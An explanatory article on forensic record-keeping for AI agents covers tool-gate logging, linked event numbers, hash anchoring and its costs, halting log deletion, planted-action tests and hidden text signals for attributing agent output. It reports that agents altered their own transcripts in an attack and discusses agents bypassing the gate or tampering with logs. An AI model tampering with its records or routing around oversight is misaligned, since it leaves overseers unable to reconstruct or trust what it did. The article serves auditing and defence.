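Software inside the agent can record what it read, what it tried and what reasoning the model provided. But an agent that can change its own files may also be able to change that record. OpenAI's agents altered some of their transcripts in the July attack. Olegård and colleagues point out that an attacker who takes over a program can tamper with logging done by any part of it. They therefore recommend treating each running program as a separate source of evidence, and the operating system as another.

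A gate in front of the tools is harder for the agent to influence, and it records what the agent asked the tool to do. However, Nian and colleagues find that such gates identify the program that made the call more reliably than the chain of requests behind it. A company that wants to know both the action and the reason needs to record at the gate and inside the agent. If the two records differ on what happened, it should trust the gate's.

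Olegård and colleagues propose joining such records with what they call "gretel numbers". Each program gives every event its own number and sends that number along with any message. The receiving program logs the number as the predecessor of its own event. For example, the clerk's chat window might log event 501, the gate event 702 with predecessor 501, and the database event 933 with predecessor 702. An investigator can start from the export in the database's log and follow the numbers back to the clerk, without comparing times. If somebody deletes event 702 from the gate's log, the database's entry still refers to it, so an investigator can see that an entry is missing.

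This improves on a hash chain, which can't reveal an entry that the gate never wrote. If an agent bypasses the gate, its export will reach the database with no number or a false one, and either could prompt an investigation. But Olegård and colleagues have built only a prototype, with two web servers and a monitor in the Linux operating system. They found that it put little extra load on the machine, but the size of the logs remained a concern. Many database protocols have no place for such a number, and the researchers haven't built the software that would spot false ones. They also designed the method for one organisation's systems, so it would not have joined the records of OpenAI and Hugging Face.

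### Who should hold the log

Outsiders can check that the company hasn't rewritten its action log only if someone else holds the log's latest hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several ways to arrange this. The company can sign a summary of the log and send it to its customers, register the hash in a public append-only log, or have a timestamping service certify it. For each method, the parties must agree beforehand on whose key or service to trust. When two companies already share an auditor, the researchers think a public log or a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper than a blockchain.

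A blockchain avoids the need for that agreement, but its cost depends heavily on the network. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At 10 million entries a day, the invented company would pay about $690,000 or $230 a day. Batches of 1,000 would reduce the daily cost on the cheaper network to $23, and at the company's average rate each batch would still fill in about nine seconds. These estimates depend on network fees and the price of Ethereum's currency, both of which can change quickly.

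An auditor also needs the payload to read the evidence behind a hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each payload with its own key, so the company can give an auditor the keys to three events and keep the other 997 private. But all the keys for a batch come from one batch key, so anyone who obtains that key, for example through a court order, can read the whole batch.

When several companies provide parts of an agent, each may hold only part of the record. The model provider may have the reasoning, the operator may have the tool calls, and the database owner may have the record of the export. The operator can ask for access to the other parts in its contracts, before anything goes wrong. It should also find out how long each company keeps its part, because the record is no longer complete once any part is deleted.

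### Stopping deletion in time

A company can suspend log deletion as soon as somebody suspects harm. If it waits until someone has established what happened, the logs may be gone. According to Inam and colleagues, security products often store logs in a fixed space that holds a few months or even days of data, and new entries replace old ones. Some may not store recent logs at all unless an analyst explicitly requests them soon after an incident.

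If a complaint arrives on day 10 in the mixed design and staff need a week to get permission to stop deletion, the payload will be gone on day 14 unless the company classed the run as risky. With the same 30-day mean delay, 37 per cent of harms are discovered within 14 days but only 21 per cent within 7. With a one-week wait for permission, the company would therefore lose almost half of the payloads that the 14-day period was meant to save. Staff on call should be able to suspend deletion immediately and ask for permission afterwards.

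Suspending all deletion would add 80 GB of payloads a day, or 2.4 TB a month, and would keep personal data from many unrelated runs. If the complaint concerns an email to an outside address, staff can instead use the action log to find the runs that sent such emails and preserve only their payloads. In the earlier example, about 3,300 runs a day sent such emails, and 14 days of their payloads would take up about 37 GB. The company could set an end date for the suspension so that it doesn't become permanent by accident.

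For the customer export, suspending deletion on day 40 is too late to save an unclassified payload. It could still preserve recent runs by the same agent or for the same clerk, which might show whether the export was part of a pattern. The company should also immediately ask the database's owner and the model provider to stop deleting their records.

### Testing the log with planted actions

A company can test its log by having an agent perform known, harmless actions and asking someone else to find them. For example, an agent could export a table of invented customers. Forty days later, a colleague would try to identify the run and the person who requested it, knowing only what a complainant would know, such as one customer's name and a rough date. This checks recording, retention and search together.

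The result estimates the chance that a search would find a real run, which an investigator needs to know to interpret a search that finds nothing. If the colleague finds 92 of 100 planted exports, that chance is about 92 per cent. An investigator who thought it 50 per cent likely that a run had happened would then lower that to about 7 per cent after a search found nothing. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of finding a run is at least 99 per cent, the company would have to plant 299 actions and find them all. MLflow suggests a related measure for samplers, the share of known incidents whose traces they kept. But a company knows mostly about incidents that left evidence, so this measure can make its records look better than they are.

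Bindschaedler and colleagues also used planted failures when they compared plain-text and structured searches. Searches of the plain log returned many false matches, and the log lacked the links needed to reconstruct the full chain from a malicious document to the harmful action.

A planted test is informative only about the routes it covers. If every planted export goes through the gate, the log may get a perfect score while missing every export made by a script. The tests should therefore include scripts, actions that one agent delegates to another, and periods when the log is overloaded or unavailable. The planted runs should not carry a label that a sampling rule or risk classifier could recognise. Even then, the tests cannot cover routes that nobody has thought of.

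### If only the text survives

Sometimes an investigator has no log, only a document or email that several agents wrote together. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose implicit execution tracing, which hides a signal in the text itself. Each agent has its own secret key. As the model chooses each token, the software uses the key and the preceding words to make some tokens slightly more likely. Readers shouldn't notice the difference, and the researchers found no significant loss of accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

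An auditor who holds all the keys can later score how well each stretch of text fits each agent's signal. She averages the scores over a short window that moves along the text. She marks a boundary wherever the best-fitting agent changes, then assigns each segment to the agent whose signal fits it best.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8 and 86.7 per cent of tokens to the right agent. Language models using the text alone, without a hidden signal, reached at most about 32 per cent. The improvement over simpler hidden signals from earlier research was much smaller, as those reached 74 to 84 per cent.

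The results were far weaker when the researchers asked which agent had caused a failure. They removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks, used the hidden signals to restore them, and then had a language model name the agent responsible. The model was right in 21.5 to 24.5 per cent of cases, compared with at most 4.2 per cent without the signals. It was right in only 33 to 54 per cent of cases even when the names were left in and the text carried the same signals, so identifying who wrote each passage is evidently much easier than identifying whose mistake caused the failure.

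This makes the method a fallback, and *Auditable Agents* likewise warns that recovery from text is no substitute for good logging. The company must have set up the keys and the altered choice of tokens before the harm occurred, which may be impossible if it rents a model and can't control how the provider generates text. Heavy rewriting gradually destroys the signal, and the researchers did not test attempts to remove or forge it. The method also identifies an agent rather than a run. If an agent writes thousands of emails a day with one key, the signal can show that it wrote a given email, but not who asked for it. For the customer export, there may be no text from the agent to examine.
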